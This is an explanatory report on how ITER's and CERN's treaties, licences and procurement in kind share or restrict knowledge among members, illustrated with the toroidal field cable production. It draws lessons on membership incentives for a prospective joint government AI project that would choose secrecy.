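# Open intellectual property at ITER and CERN, and what a joint AI project gives up by choosing secrecy

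## What are ITER and CERN, and what kinds of knowledge can a joint project share?

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members, including the European Union, are building in the south of France. CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva with 25 member states. They are two of the best-known joint government science projects, and each one's founding treaty includes a promise to spread what the project learns. Many proposals for a joint artificial intelligence (AI) project would instead restrict what staff and member governments may know.

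The contrast is a puzzle because a joint project needs members, and members expect something for their money. If openness helped persuade governments to join ITER and CERN and stay, a secretive AI project would have to attract them in some other way. Such a project would lose less through secrecy than one might fear if openness had little to do with those decisions.

### The two organisations

ITER is a tokamak, a machine in which magnets hold a ring of hydrogen gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse and release energy. Its purpose is to show that fusion is feasible as a source of power. China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, signed the treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006. The Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). According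 to ITER's page about its members, Europe contributes 45.6 percent of the construction cost and each of the other six members contributes 9.1 percent. Nine tenths of the contributions are in kind, which means that members provide finished components, systems or buildings instead of cash. Each member has set up a Domestic Agency, which orders the parts from industry and delivers them.

In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put ITER's cost to Europe alone at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion, as Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*.

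The seven parties that signed the ITER agreement in 2006 are still its members. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes how Russia has kept its role despite EU sanctions. The United Kingdom left the European membership after Brexit, and Switzerland returned to it on 1 January 2026, when it joined Fusion for Energy, the European Domestic Agency. Australia, Kazakhstan and Canada have technical cooperation agreements with ITER but are not members.

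ITER has not yet run any fusion experiments because its machine is still being built. By the end of July 2026, builders had installed six of the nine sectors of its core, almost six months ahead of schedule, and they expected to install the last about a year later, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Anything ITER's members have learned from the machine so far has come from designing and building it.

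CERN is half a century older than ITER. Twelve European states signed the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in September 1954. The convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and rules out work for military requirements. Every three years the CERN Council sets a scale of contributions based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years with available statistics. It may make allowances for special circumstances, such as a low income per head. Each state has one vote in the Council whatever it pays. ITER's members vote when they cannot reach a consensus, and their votes are weighted in proportion to their contributions, though some decisions, such as admitting a new member, must be unanimous.

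CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, the newest being Estonia (2024) and Slovenia (2025). CERN also has eleven associate members, including India, Brazil and Ukraine. Chile became the latest on 2 April 2026, and its status entitles it to representation at the Council and two of its committees (CERN, 2026). Japan and the United States are observers for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine. Over 600 institutes and universities use the facilities, many of them in non-member countries.

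CERN and ITER word their promises of openness differently. CERN's results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available", which excludes nobody. ITER and its members must support the "widest appropriate dissemination" of what they generate, and the word "appropriate" allows members to license inventions to one another without giving outsiders the same right.

### Four kinds of knowledge

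What a project learns can take several forms, and they do not travel equally well.

Published results are the easiest kind of knowledge to share. In 1982 physicists at the ASDEX tokamak in Germany found that under certain conditions a plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in a fusion machine) suddenly holds its heat much better. They published the finding, researchers reproduced it at other tokamaks, and ITER's designers have relied on it. A close parallel in AI is the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, which Google researchers described in a public paper in 2017. After publication, neither the physicists nor Google could keep the knowledge from anyone who could read the paper.

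To patent an invention, the inventor must describe it publicly, and in return the law lets the inventor decide who may use it for a number of years. If a supplier to ITER patented a better way to cool the reactor wall, its rivals could read how the method works but would need a licence to use it. Google patented dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples. The technique was still described in the open literature. Because a patent restricts the use of an invention but not knowledge of it, permission to use the invention is worth something to a member only if the member wants to use it and would otherwise have to pay or go without.

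Documented trade secrets are written know-how that the owner keeps confidential. In October 2026, Fusion for Energy and the firms Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto finished Europe's last sector of the ITER vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). A written procedure for welding such a sector, including which seams to weld first, at what heat, and how much warping to allow for, is a trade secret for as long as its owner keeps it confidential. The AI equivalent is a training recipe, which records the data a developer used, in what proportions and with what settings.

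Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are also kept in a confidential file. Anyone with a copy can run the model but may still have little idea how to make the next one. A project could therefore give its members the weights and withhold the training method. It could also explain the method and withhold the weights, so that members would know how to train a model but would not have a copy of this one. Fusion has no real equivalent, because a reactor can't be copied like a file.

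The last kind is tacit know-how, the skill and experience that no document fully conveys. An engineer who has watched several vessel sectors distort during welding develops a sense of when another is about to. An AI researcher who has seen many large training runs go wrong can often tell which odd readings to ignore and which are reason to stop the run. The researcher can often also tell which results from small experiments are likely to hold at a larger scale. People acquire this know-how by doing the work, or by working for some time beside those who do.

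A treaty can require members to share the first three kinds of knowledge, because each exists as a text or a file that one party can hand to another. Tacit know-how is harder to legislate for. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016), written by a member of ITER's legal staff, counts "industrial knowhow and processes" as part of the intellectual property (IP) that the members share, along with inventions and experimental results. ITER's *Intellectual property* gives a narrower legal definition, under which confidential know-how may count as IP only if it is unpublished and "in written or otherwise documented form". What an experienced welder knows but has never written down falls outside that definition, so members have no duty to license it. However, the treaty also lets members second staff and send visiting researchers to ITER, and these people take home what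 they have learned.

### Which benefits give a state a reason to pay

Suppose the households in a street form a club that puts on a fireworks display every summer and keeps a swimming pool behind a locked gate. The display is a public good because everyone in the street can watch it, including those who paid nothing. The pool has room for many swimmers at once, but only members have a key, so economists call it a club good, or more plainly, a members-only benefit. A household's outside option is what it can get without joining the club or after leaving it, such as a swim at the public baths across town.

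An invented example shows how the three interact. A household values the fireworks at €40 a year, the pool at €500 and the public baths, after paying for tickets, at €150. The club's fee is €300. The household gets 40 + 500 − 300 = €240 as a member and 40 + 150 = €190 as a non-member, so it joins. Because it enjoys the fireworks either way, the club could make them ten times as good without giving it any further reason to pay. But if the baths improve until they are worth €250, the household does better outside the club (€290 against €240), even though nothing at the club has got worse.

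The same holds for states. They have a reason to pay for membership only if it brings benefits that non-members lack. A state gains by joining if *M* − *c* > *O*, where *M* is the value of the members-only benefits, *c* is the state's contribution and *O* is the value of its outside option.

Large payers complicate this. If the club cannot afford the fireworks without one household's fee, that household must join to see them, so the display becomes a reason to pay after all. The condition is then *P* + *M* − *c* > *O*, where *P* is the value to the state of whatever public good would disappear if it stayed out. For a small contributor, *P* is close to zero, because the project would go ahead much the same without it. For Europe, which bears almost half the cost of building ITER, *P* is probably considerable. A government may also pay out of fairness or to support its alliances, but the formula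 can include these motives only by stretching *M* to cover them.

ITER must publish its scientific results after a reasonable period for securing legal protection, and countries that never contributed can then read them. This weakens part of ITER's case for membership, which is that members pay a portion of the costs and receive all of the scientific results and all of the generated IP, meaning the intellectual property that arises in carrying out the project. Only members have a right to a licence, and they may also get a head start from being close to the work. CERN has fewer exclusive benefits of this kind to offer because it must share its results with everyone, so its members' reward has to come from something other than the physics.

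Tacit know-how is exclusive even without legal protection, because people have to be present to acquire it. Membership in a joint project is not enough. The know-how goes to the firms and laboratories that did the particular piece of work, and another member that paid just as much may get none of it.

### Need-to-know secrecy and the missing AI project

Under need-to-know secrecy, each person or member receives only the information required for their own task. A government that supplied electricity and buildings for an AI project would learn how much power the computers draw but nothing about how the models work. An engineer who prepared the training data might never find out what the finished model can do.

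Keeping knowledge from outsiders is different from restricting it among members. A project can be closed to the world and open among its members. This may even make membership more attractive, because it turns knowledge that would have been a public good into a members-only benefit. A need-to-know rule also restricts what members can learn, so it takes away know-how as a reward for them. Neither ITER nor CERN has such a rule as its general principle, though both treaties make some allowance for security. The CERN convention, for example, lets a member state withhold information it has if the state considers that sharing it would harm its security. That exception covers what a state already knows and does not change CERN's duty to publish its own results.

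A joint AI project here means one that several governments own or oversee in order to develop the most capable AI systems. As of early December 2026, none exists on the scale of ITER or CERN, although governments have proposed related efforts. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Such a body would supervise developers but would not build AI itself. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) describes a better-funded scheme from the same month, in which 19 EU countries intend to direct over €10 billion into industrial AI technologies. The scheme aims to create a European AI ecosystem rather than a shared laboratory working on the most capable models.

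The nearest thing to a joint AI project was launched only days ago. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory with public and private backers. The Élysée's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) promises an initial sum of more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of seed money over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of computing on specialised AI chips each year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Europe's bill for ITER is about 25 times the initial €1 billion, and CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs every year. The laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with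 private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its founders have already committed, at least on paper, to making EFAI an open laboratory whose research follows the principles of open science.

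## What must ITER members share with one another, and what may they keep?

ITER's members have the strongest duty to share what they invent during the project and the weakest duty to share trade secrets that their companies already had. Article 10 of the treaty sets out the general duty to spread knowledge. An annex on information and intellectual property, published with the treaty in the Official Journal of the European Union, puts that duty into practice through licences whose terms vary by use.

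### The licences

The annex separates generated IP from background IP, which either predates the treaty or comes from outside the project, such as a method that a company developed for another customer. Owners keep both kinds. A member or contractor that invents something for ITER may patent it in any country. The other members receive a non-exclusive licence, so the owner can still use the invention and license it to others.

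The table shows what a member owes the other members when its Domestic Agency or one of its contractors owns the IP.

| | Publicly funded fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated IP | Must license. Free. Irrevocable. | Must license. May charge. May revoke only if the licensee breaks the contract. | No duty to license, though the treaty encourages it. Price and revocation depend on the contract. |
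| Background IP that is not confidential | Must license if it is part of an item supplied to ITER and the project needs it. Free. Irrevocable. | Must make best efforts to offer either the component or a licence. May charge. May revoke a licence only if the licensee breaks the contract. | No duty to license, though the treaty encourages it. Any licence must be open to all members on equal terms. Price and revocation depend on the contract. |
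| Confidential background information | Must make best efforts to offer either a paid licence or the finished item, if the project needs the information. May revoke a licence only if the licensee breaks the contract. | Same as for other background IP. | Same as for other background IP. |

The free licences for public research are the most important part of the agreement. If a Korean supplier invents a better joint for magnet cables, India can use it in its public fusion programme and pass the licence on to laboratories in India. Korea cannot withdraw its permission later, even if the two governments fall out.

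The owner of intellectual property may charge other members for using it in commercial fusion. The treaty sets no price, but the owner must offer other members terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else, at home or abroad. This rule protects members well only if the owner already has paying licensees, because otherwise they have no price to compare.

Background IP is what members' companies knew before they started work on ITER. Members must license it for free only if a contractor has built it into an item for ITER and the project needs it to build, run or repair the machine. The second condition does not apply if the ITER Council, where the members vote, decided before the procurement that a licence was necessary. Members can pass these licences on only to research institutes and universities.

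Companies have the most to lose from sharing confidential background information, such as a secret manufacturing process. The ITER Organization, which is assembling the machine and will run it, gets a free and irrevocable licence to this information because it may have to repair a supplier's component itself. The supplier marks the information as confidential and hands it over under a confidentiality arrangement. The ITER Organization may use it only for purposes such as construction, operation, repair and safety, and must pay for any damage that misuse causes.

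Other members get much less, because the owner need only make its "best efforts" to sell their public research programmes either a licence or the same item. A company can therefore keep its secret by selling the part. The governments that paid for the machine have no right to see the secret, but the engineers who maintain it may do so under what is in effect a small need-to-know rule.

Members can use the ITER Organization's own inventions on easier terms. The organization owns whatever its staff invent, including staff seconded by members, and must license these inventions to all members free of charge for fusion research and development. It must also license them for commercial use, which the treaty does not limit to fusion. A member that wants to use a new sensor in its aircraft industry therefore has a right to a licence if ITER's staff invented the sensor, but has to negotiate if a supplier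 did.

### Where the duty to share stops

Only documented know-how counts as IP, so a company's obligations depend heavily on whether and when it wrote the know-how down. A welding recipe that a company develops and documents during an ITER contract is generated IP, and other members' public laboratories can have it free. If the company had written the same recipe for another customer a year earlier, it could charge the laboratories for the recipe or sell them finished parts instead. Companies therefore have a reason to present new know-how as old or to leave it unwritten. Contracts can help with the first problem, but the second is harder because a contract can require reports but cannot make a company write down everything its workers have learned.

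ITER may also hold back its scientific results for a "reasonable period" before it must publish them. This allows time to apply for patents, because in many countries an inventor who publishes before applying loses the right to one. The treaty does not specify the length of the period.

Export controls could weaken the sharing more than either of these limits. Under Article 20(5), nothing in the treaty requires members to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to their own export control laws. Each government writes those laws, so a member could put a class of superconducting magnets on its control list and then refuse to send the technology to another member, even though Article 10 entitles all members to equal treatment. Article 20 also requires members to use what they receive from the project only for peaceful purposes, and bars them from passing it to anyone who would use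 it to make nuclear weapons.

Members may license generated IP to companies in countries outside ITER, but only under rules that the Council has adopted unanimously. Any member could therefore have blocked rules it thought too generous to outsiders.

### How the rules reach companies

Governments signed the treaty, but much of the know-how belongs to companies, so members must pass their duties on through contracts. *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* (Grammatico, 2013) describes the main safeguard against relabelling new know-how as old. A company must declare its background IP before it wins the contract, and can change the declaration later only if the ITER Organization accepts its reasons. It cannot claim halfway through the work that its reports are confidential because they contain trade secrets.

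On ITER's *Declaration Form (Background Intellectual Property Right)* (2024), a company lists each piece of background IP, who owns it and whether the project needs it. The company also lists the licences it has already granted, with their countries, royalties and expiry dates. These details could later help a member check whether the company is offering it fair terms.

Under Fusion for Energy's *Intellectual Property Provisions*, a model text for European contracts, a company cannot claim ownership of background IP that it failed to identify clearly, and it must report new results without delay. If it applies for a patent on the contract's subject within two years of finishing the work, without Fusion for Energy's agreement, the invention counts as project work unless the company can show that it arose independently.

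European contracts differ on who owns the new IP. In this model text, Fusion for Energy and the company own it in equal shares. In another version, which Fusion for Energy has presented to industry, the agency becomes the sole owner and encourages the company to exploit the invention commercially. The company keeps its background IP in both versions.

Companies that sign the model text also need written permission from Fusion for Energy before they publish what they have learned. If they want to license a jointly owned invention for nuclear applications outside the territory of the agency's members, they must ask first, and the agency has 45 days to object. It can refuse if it considers the licence contrary to the defence interests of EU states. So officials check individual disclosures for security even in a project with an open treaty.

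### An invented example

Suppose a German firm wins a contract from Fusion for Energy to weld steel parts for ITER. It uses a secret welding recipe that it wrote down years earlier for a shipbuilder. During the job, its engineers invent a scanning tool that finds cracks inside the welds, and the firm and Fusion for Energy patent it together.

The firm declares the recipe before it signs the contract and marks it as confidential. Fusion for Energy gets a free licence to the recipe so that it can use the parts. The ITER Organization gets a free licence so that it can repair the parts, and it must keep the recipe confidential. A public laboratory in Japan would like to weld steel the same way, but it has no right to see the recipe. The firm must seriously try to sell the laboratory either a licence or finished parts, and it offers parts. A private fusion company in Korea gets the same offer.

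The scanning tool is shared much more widely. Japan receives a free, irrevocable licence and passes it on to the laboratory. The Korean company gets a licence through its government but has to pay. If a French company already uses the tool for a royalty of 3 percent, the owners cannot demand 5 percent from Korea. A Korean shipyard that wants to scan hulls must negotiate with the owners, who may refuse. An Australian fusion company can read the patent, but it can get a licence only under the Council's rules for outsiders.

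The firm's welders also learn how this steel warps as it cools, and nobody writes it down. That knowledge stays with the firm, which can use it to win its next contract.

At the end of the job, the Japanese laboratory can inspect welds as well as the German firm can, but it still cannot make them. ITER's rules give members generous access to knowledge created during the project, but a member that wanted to build its own reactor would also need a good deal of knowledge that existed before the project. A joint AI project would face the same difficulty if it recruited existing developers, because much of what the members hoped to learn would be know-how that the developers had brought with them.

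### What a member takes with it when it leaves

Any member except Euratom, the host, may give notice of withdrawal once the treaty has been in force for ten years, which it had been by 2017. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so a member that gave notice in the 2027 financial year would leave at the end of the 2028 financial year.

A member that leaves ITER still owes its contribution to the construction cost, under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union. If it leaves once ITER is operating, it must also pay its share of the cost of decommissioning the facilities.

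A member that withdraws keeps all its existing rights and duties over IP, "in particular all granted licenses", under Article 9.2 of the annex. It must therefore go on honouring the licences it owes to others. It would have no claim to inventions that the remaining members made afterwards because, under the annex, only members have rights to those.

A state therefore has no reason to stay for the know-how it has already received, only for what it still expects to learn. At ITER that may be considerable, because the machine has not yet run. A treaty that cancelled licences on departure would give members more reason to stay, but it would also make joining less attractive, since no laboratory would want to build a research programme on an invention it might have to stop using.

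### How much sharing the database shows

Members and contractors record their background declarations and new inventions in a central database, and an Intellectual Property Board at the ITER Organization monitors it. Takano explains that recording an invention makes it available to the other Domestic Agencies and makes a licence possible. Since 2009, specialists from every Domestic Agency have met ITER's experts once a year to discuss the database, publications and each member's progress.

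One invention in the database is a clamp for assembling the converters that Korea supplies to ITER, which turn alternating current into direct current. Hyun-Kook Shin, who worked at the Korean Domestic Agency, designed it. Three people used to do the job by hand, and with the clamp one person can do it faster. The Korean team patented the clamp, and other members can obtain a licence to use it. Such licences are free and irrevocable in nearly every case, according to an undated ITER article.

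The same article reported 33 records in the database, or fewer than five per member. The number of inventions may have been lower, because the database also holds licences and declarations. ITER added that the pace was picking up, and the total has probably grown since. The article did not give the number of licences, so the count does not show how often one member has used another's invention.

There are at least two possible reasons for so low a figure. Companies that build parts to somebody else's design may not invent much that they can patent, and they may not report what they do invent. Kijung Jung, who headed the Korean agency, said that companies needed education, training and incentives to produce and share IP, and that the legal framework could be very unfamiliar to them. Korea appointed an officer for this and trained its suppliers to upload their records. The agency's host institute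 could compensate inventors on the agency's staff.

### The opening to private fusion companies

When the members signed the treaty in 2006, ITER had hardly any private fusion industry to share with. ITER's *The conversation deepens* (2026) quotes an industry representative as saying that investors have since put more than $10 billion into private fusion. The companies wanted ITER's design documents and the lessons from its mistakes more than its patents. In late 2023 the ITER Council asked the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies to engage with these companies.

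More than thirty companies came to a first workshop in May 2024, where several described how hard it was to get information. David Kingham of the British company Tokamak Energy said that personal contacts with ITER scientists had helped but could not replace an official procedure. Companies worried about paying for tests that ITER had already done. ITER explained that the project had produced an estimated one million documents or more, which nobody had catalogued adequately. Many also contained background IP belonging to others, so someone had to check them before release.

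In November 2024, ITER set up an official procedure for sharing documents with companies. According to ITER's *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*, a company based in a member country can request documents from the project's archive. Staff check them for export restrictions and other owners' IP, and the company signs a user agreement. In April 2025, 14 companies had requests in progress for 600 documents, according to ITER Business Forum's *IBF 25 Private Sector Perspectives* (2025). A year later, ITER had shared more than 10,000 documents.

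That is a large increase, but 10,000 documents are only about one percent of the estimated archive, and the count does not measure how useful they were. The procedure is also sometimes slow. Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026) quotes ITER's Alain Bécoulet as saying that "a company should be nominated by a member", and reports that companies normally go through their Domestic Agency with a specific technical need. It advises companies, especially smaller ones, to continue their own development instead of depending on ITER's help.

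Only ITER members have access to the archive, and a government can cite this benefit when its own fusion companies ask what ITER does for them. Science|Business reported at the time of the first workshop that companies based wholly in Britain could not expect to receive all of ITER's knowledge.

ITER has made other material available to everyone. In late 2025 it released two sets of software as open source, one for modelling plasmas and the other for simulating the system that controls them. ITER owned the core of both, but before releasing them it needed the agreement of everyone whose background IP they contained. It is also publishing a two-volume handbook on the machine's design and the lessons of building it, and anyone can download the chapters published so far. Because non-members can use all of this material too, it adds nothing to the case for membership.

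Some of the new arrangements let companies visit the site and consult ITER's experts. Two companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems of the United States and ENN of China, have completed the formal steps to join meetings of the specialist groups in which members' scientists coordinate their research. A third, TAE Technologies of California, has signed a cooperation agreement with ITER that centres on neutral beams, which heat a plasma by firing fast atoms into it. ITER's *We can go so much faster together* (2025) reports that TAE's representative named five areas in which ITER's work was highly relevant, even though TAE's machine is not a tokamak. At the 2024 workshop, companies also asked to second their employees to ITER, which would require the members' agreement and steady funding.

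ITER's managers once expected to build the machine first and share the knowledge afterwards. They began sharing it before the machine was finished, partly because of ITER's delays. Fusion Energy Insights says the workshops arose from a need to show that the project was still valuable after its schedule had slipped. The Council, which represents the governments that fund ITER, has welcomed the change. In 2025 it recognised the value "for all Members" of working with private companies, according to ITER.

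## Does building ITER in pieces spread know-how, and at what cost?

ITER's licences cannot transfer what workers learn on the job and never write down. To spread that knowledge, the project relies on its members to build most of the machine themselves, as contributions in kind. The ITER Organization's *Manufacturing for ITER* gives the purpose as "allowing all Members to gain direct industrial experience in key fusion technologies". Members have learned a lot about the parts they make but much less about the parts others make. Dividing the work has also made the machine harder to design and assemble.

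### How a member pays with a part

The members first needed a way to compare the value of a steel vessel from Korea with that of a magnet from Europe, because wages, material prices and exchange rates differ between countries and change over the years. The negotiators created an accounting currency, the ITER Unit of Account, and the project values every package of components in it. They divided the components according to what each member wanted to make and could make, so that the value of each member's components added up to its share of the project.

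For each package of work, the ITER Organization and a member's Domestic Agency sign a Procurement Arrangement, which contains the technical specifications and authorises the agency to start, as the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* explains. The agency then invites bids under its own country's rules, mostly from domestic companies, and supervises the winner. By the end of 2024, the seven agencies had signed 121 arrangements and placed about 4,000 design and manufacturing contracts, according to the ITER Organization's annual report for that year.

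One arrangement with the United States, Minihane's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (2012), covers two instruments for measuring the plasma and a port plug, a steel assembly that closes an opening in the vessel and holds instruments. The whole package is worth 4,455 Units of Account, which the United States earns as credit in stages rather than all at delivery. Each time its agency reaches a milestone, it sends ITER the evidence, and ITER has 45 days to accept or reject it. If ITER does not respond in that time, the evidence counts as accepted.

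The American agency must also obtain any export licences and deliver the parts to the site, where ITER takes ownership after a first inspection. If a hidden manufacturing defect appears later, the agency must repair or replace the part free of charge. This duty lasts for two years or until the machine's first plasma, whichever comes sooner.

The European Commission's *Mid-term progress report in accordance with Article 5b of the Council Decision* (2019) points out that the credit reflects the value ITER and its members agreed for the work, regardless of its actual cost. A member earns no extra credit if its supplier goes over budget, and it keeps the saving if it finds a cheaper way to do the work. The total cost of ITER is hard to establish because most of the spending takes place inside the members at their own prices. Members also contribute cash, which is easier to count. They had paid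 €5.35 billion by the end of 2024.

### The cable for the toroidal field coils

The superconducting cable for ITER's toroidal field coils is the best test of whether building in pieces spreads know-how, because six of the seven members made some of it. The coils are 18 D-shaped magnets, each 14 metres tall, that surround the vessel and confine the plasma. ITER also ordered a spare. The cable consists of 900 superconducting wires and 522 copper wires twisted together. Workers pull it through a steel tube up to 760 metres long, then squeeze the tube tight around it. The superconducting wires contain niobium-tin, which stays superconducting in strong magnetic fields but is brittle.

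The shares below come from the ITER Organization's annual report. The information on suppliers and factories comes from *Challenges and Status of ITER Conductor Production*, by Devred, Backbier and colleagues.

| Member | Share of the cable | Makers of niobium-tin wire based there | Where workers put the cable into its tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25.0% | Hitachi, Jastec | Kitakyushu |
| Europe | 20.2% | BEAS | Chivasso, Italy |
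| Korea | 20.2% | KAT (new) | Chivasso, by the European supplier |
| Russia | 19.3% | ChMP (new) | Protvino |
| United States | 7.8% | Luvata, OST | Tallahassee |
| China | 7.5% | WST (new) | Hefei |
| India | None | None | None |

Production for ITER raised the world's output of niobium-tin wire from about 15 tonnes a year to about 100. The eight suppliers had made more than 500 tonnes for ITER by the time production ended in the summer of 2015 (Vostner, Jewell and Pong, 2017, *Statistical analysis of the Nb3Sn strand production for the ITER toroidal field*).

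Five of the eight wire suppliers were already well established. The governments of China, Korea and Russia set up the other three to meet their obligations to ITER. Vostner and colleagues compared how steadily the eight factories ran and found that the three newcomers had reached the same level as the older five. This is the clearest evidence that ITER spread an industrial skill, since China, Korea and Russia each ended the project with a wire maker that could compete for other orders.

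The finished cable also worked when engineers tested short lengths at SULTAN, a laboratory in Villigen, Switzerland, and the only place in the world that could test cable of this kind at full size. A superconductor carries current without resistance only while it is cold enough, so they measured how warm each sample could get before resistance appeared. ITER required that temperature to be at least 5.8 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) after 1,000 cycles of raising the current to 68,000 amperes and lowering it again.

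One early Japanese sample fell short of the requirement. Devred and colleagues think the fault lay in the sample rather than the cable, because technicians had cut the sample from the front end, where pulling the cable through its tube loosens the twist. Japan's next samples, cut from elsewhere, passed. Bruzzone, Stepanov and colleagues (2014), in *Summary of the Test Results of ITER Conductors in SULTAN*, reported that every toroidal field sample had met the requirement, with results from 5.8 to 6.6 kelvin depending on the supplier.

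After production ended, *Performance analysis of the toroidal field ITER production conductors* (Breschi, Macioce and Devred, 2017) reported averages of 6.0 and 6.4 kelvin for the two main types of wire. Most samples lost roughly another tenth of a degree when engineers warmed them to room temperature and cooled them again. The requirement did not cover that step, and some specialists doubt that a four-metre sample shows how a whole magnet would respond to it.

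Unusually, repeated loading did not weaken Russia's cable. Bruzzone and colleagues suspect the reason is the chromium coating that the Russian supplier put on its wires. The coating is rougher than other suppliers' and seems to change how the wires rub against one another. So a company new to the business made the cable that best withstood repeated loading, apparently without planning to.

### What the six members learned from one another

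Little of the newcomers' success seems to have come from older suppliers teaching them. ITER specified what the wire had to do and let each supplier decide how to make it. Four chose one manufacturing process and four chose another. ITER recorded every supplier's test results in a central database but kept each supplier's data strictly confidential. Even when Vostner and colleagues published their comparison two years after production ended, they labelled the suppliers A to H. Although ITER's treaty promises wide sharing, the suppliers in effect worked under a need-to-know rule.

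The members shared their testing methods much more freely. Suppliers measured wire from every batch, and independent laboratories repeated all the measurements at first and about a quarter of them by the end. ITER chose CERN as the reference laboratory. One supplier kept reporting lower energy losses than the outside laboratory did. CERN confirmed the outside laboratory's figures, and the investigators concluded that the supplier was damaging its samples while preparing them. Devred and colleagues call the testing instrumental to the success of all eight suppliers, especially the new ones, and say it exposed problems nobody would otherwise have noticed.

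People from ITER, the agencies and the suppliers also met twice a year from 2008 to 2015. The ITER Organization's *Team work celebrated at last Conductor Meeting* says the hardest task was getting everyone to adopt the same quality controls. When several suppliers had trouble with the purity of the copper in their wire, an investigation led three of them to change how they heated it.

A design solution also passed between members when one of them ran into trouble. Japan makes the cable for the central solenoid, the magnet in the middle of the machine, and the United States turns that cable into the magnet. Around 2010, Japan's first samples kept losing performance under repeated loads. The ITER Organization, with help from the US project office and the American wire maker OST, tested four variants and found that a tighter twist solved the problem. Japan then used the tighter twist with wire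 from three Japanese suppliers, and those samples passed. The French atomic energy commission had recommended tight twists since the early 1990s, nearly twenty years before others adopted them in response to this failure.

Such a solution is easy to share because an engineer can write it down as a set of measurements. Other knowledge, much of it tacit, stayed in the factories. At one supplier that Vostner and colleagues studied, wires suddenly began to break more often although the manufacturing process had not changed. The main cause was a new layout of the factory floor. Another supplier wasted less and less material as its staff got better at preparing the ends of the wire for drawing.

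The tests also gave researchers the largest technical database on cables of this kind, which they still use. *On the Evaluation of Current Sharing Temperature Within Conductors of ITER Toroidal* (Louzguiti, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it to improve predictions of a cable's performance from tests of its wires.

### Which members learned what

The cable is an exception because ITER divided few other components among so many members. The annual report for 2024 shows how uneven the distribution is.

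| Component | Members that make it |
|---|---|
| Toroidal field cable | China, Europe, Japan, Korea, Russia, United States |
| Gyrotrons (tubes that heat the plasma with microwaves) | Europe, India, Japan, Russia |
| First wall panels, which face the plasma | China, Europe, Russia |
| Vacuum vessel sectors | Europe, Korea |
| Toroidal field coil windings | Europe, Japan |
| Poloidal field coils, which shape the plasma | Europe, Russia |
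| Toroidal field coil structures | Japan |
| Central solenoid modules | United States |
| Cryostat (the chamber that encloses the machine and keeps the magnets cold) | India |
| Thermal shield | Korea |
| Correction coils and magnet supports | China |

As ITER states, all members gain industrial experience, because each makes something difficult, but not every member gains experience in every key technology. India built the whole cryostat but makes no part of the magnets. Korea supplied a fifth of the toroidal field cable but paid the European supplier to put it into its tubes, so Korean industry did not learn that step. Europe has by far the widest experience, as expected, since it pays almost half the cost of construction.

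The division of work matters most for the fuel. ITER will burn tritium, a scarce, radioactive form of hydrogen, and any reactor of the same kind must recover and reuse the unburned tritium. The United States is responsible for cleaning the exhaust gas, Europe for separating the forms of hydrogen, Korea for storing and delivering the fuel, and Japan for removing tritium from the air. A member that wanted its own power plant would need all four skills but will have practised only one of them at ITER. The work has also barely begun. By the end of 2024, none of these four members had earned more than 5.4 percent of the credit for its system.

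The treaty provides members with licences and documents for the parts they do not make. These are more useful to a country whose engineers have built something similar. Russian engineers who have wound one poloidal field coil can probably make good use of European drawings for the other five, whereas a country that has never wound a large magnet would have much more to learn.

ITER itself is the one place where people can see the machine as a whole and learn how to make all its parts fit and run together. The members' shares of the jobs there are also far from equal. At the end of 2024 the ITER Organization employed 1,092 people, of whom 699 came from Europe, 97 from China, 93 from Russia, 41 from the United States and 24 from India. India has the same share of the construction cost as China but only about a quarter as many staff.

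Manufacturing skill can also fade. *Achieving Industry Buy In* (Biagioni, 2017), a presentation by the European agency's head of procurement, lists uneven demand among the main difficulties for companies that supply large science projects. A wire factory that expanded for ITER needs another large customer once the order ends. Vostner and colleagues expected the next large orders to come from CERN's upgrade of its main collider and the larger machine CERN hopes to build after it.

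### What the division has cost

One obvious cost is duplicated production lines. Putting cable into its tube requires a line 800 to 1,000 metres long. One line, or perhaps two, could have served all the members, but they built five, four of which worked only for ITER. The American line, in Tallahassee, handled 7.8 percent of the cable, about 7 of the 89 kilometres.

The extra cost of having six members buy the wire separately is much harder to estimate. Published prices from around 2009 were €600 to €700 a kilogram, and some contracts were priced at about €400. Vostner and colleagues caution that members disclosed little about their contracts and that national considerations influenced some purchases.

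Training newcomers also took time. ITER required suppliers to weld the steel tubes according to an American engineering code, and European law required a safety mark on the equipment for lifting the finished spools. Devred and colleagues report that China and Russia had little experience with such procedures and lost up to a year. A buyer who cared only about speed would have chosen companies that already knew the rules, but then China and Russia would not have learned them.

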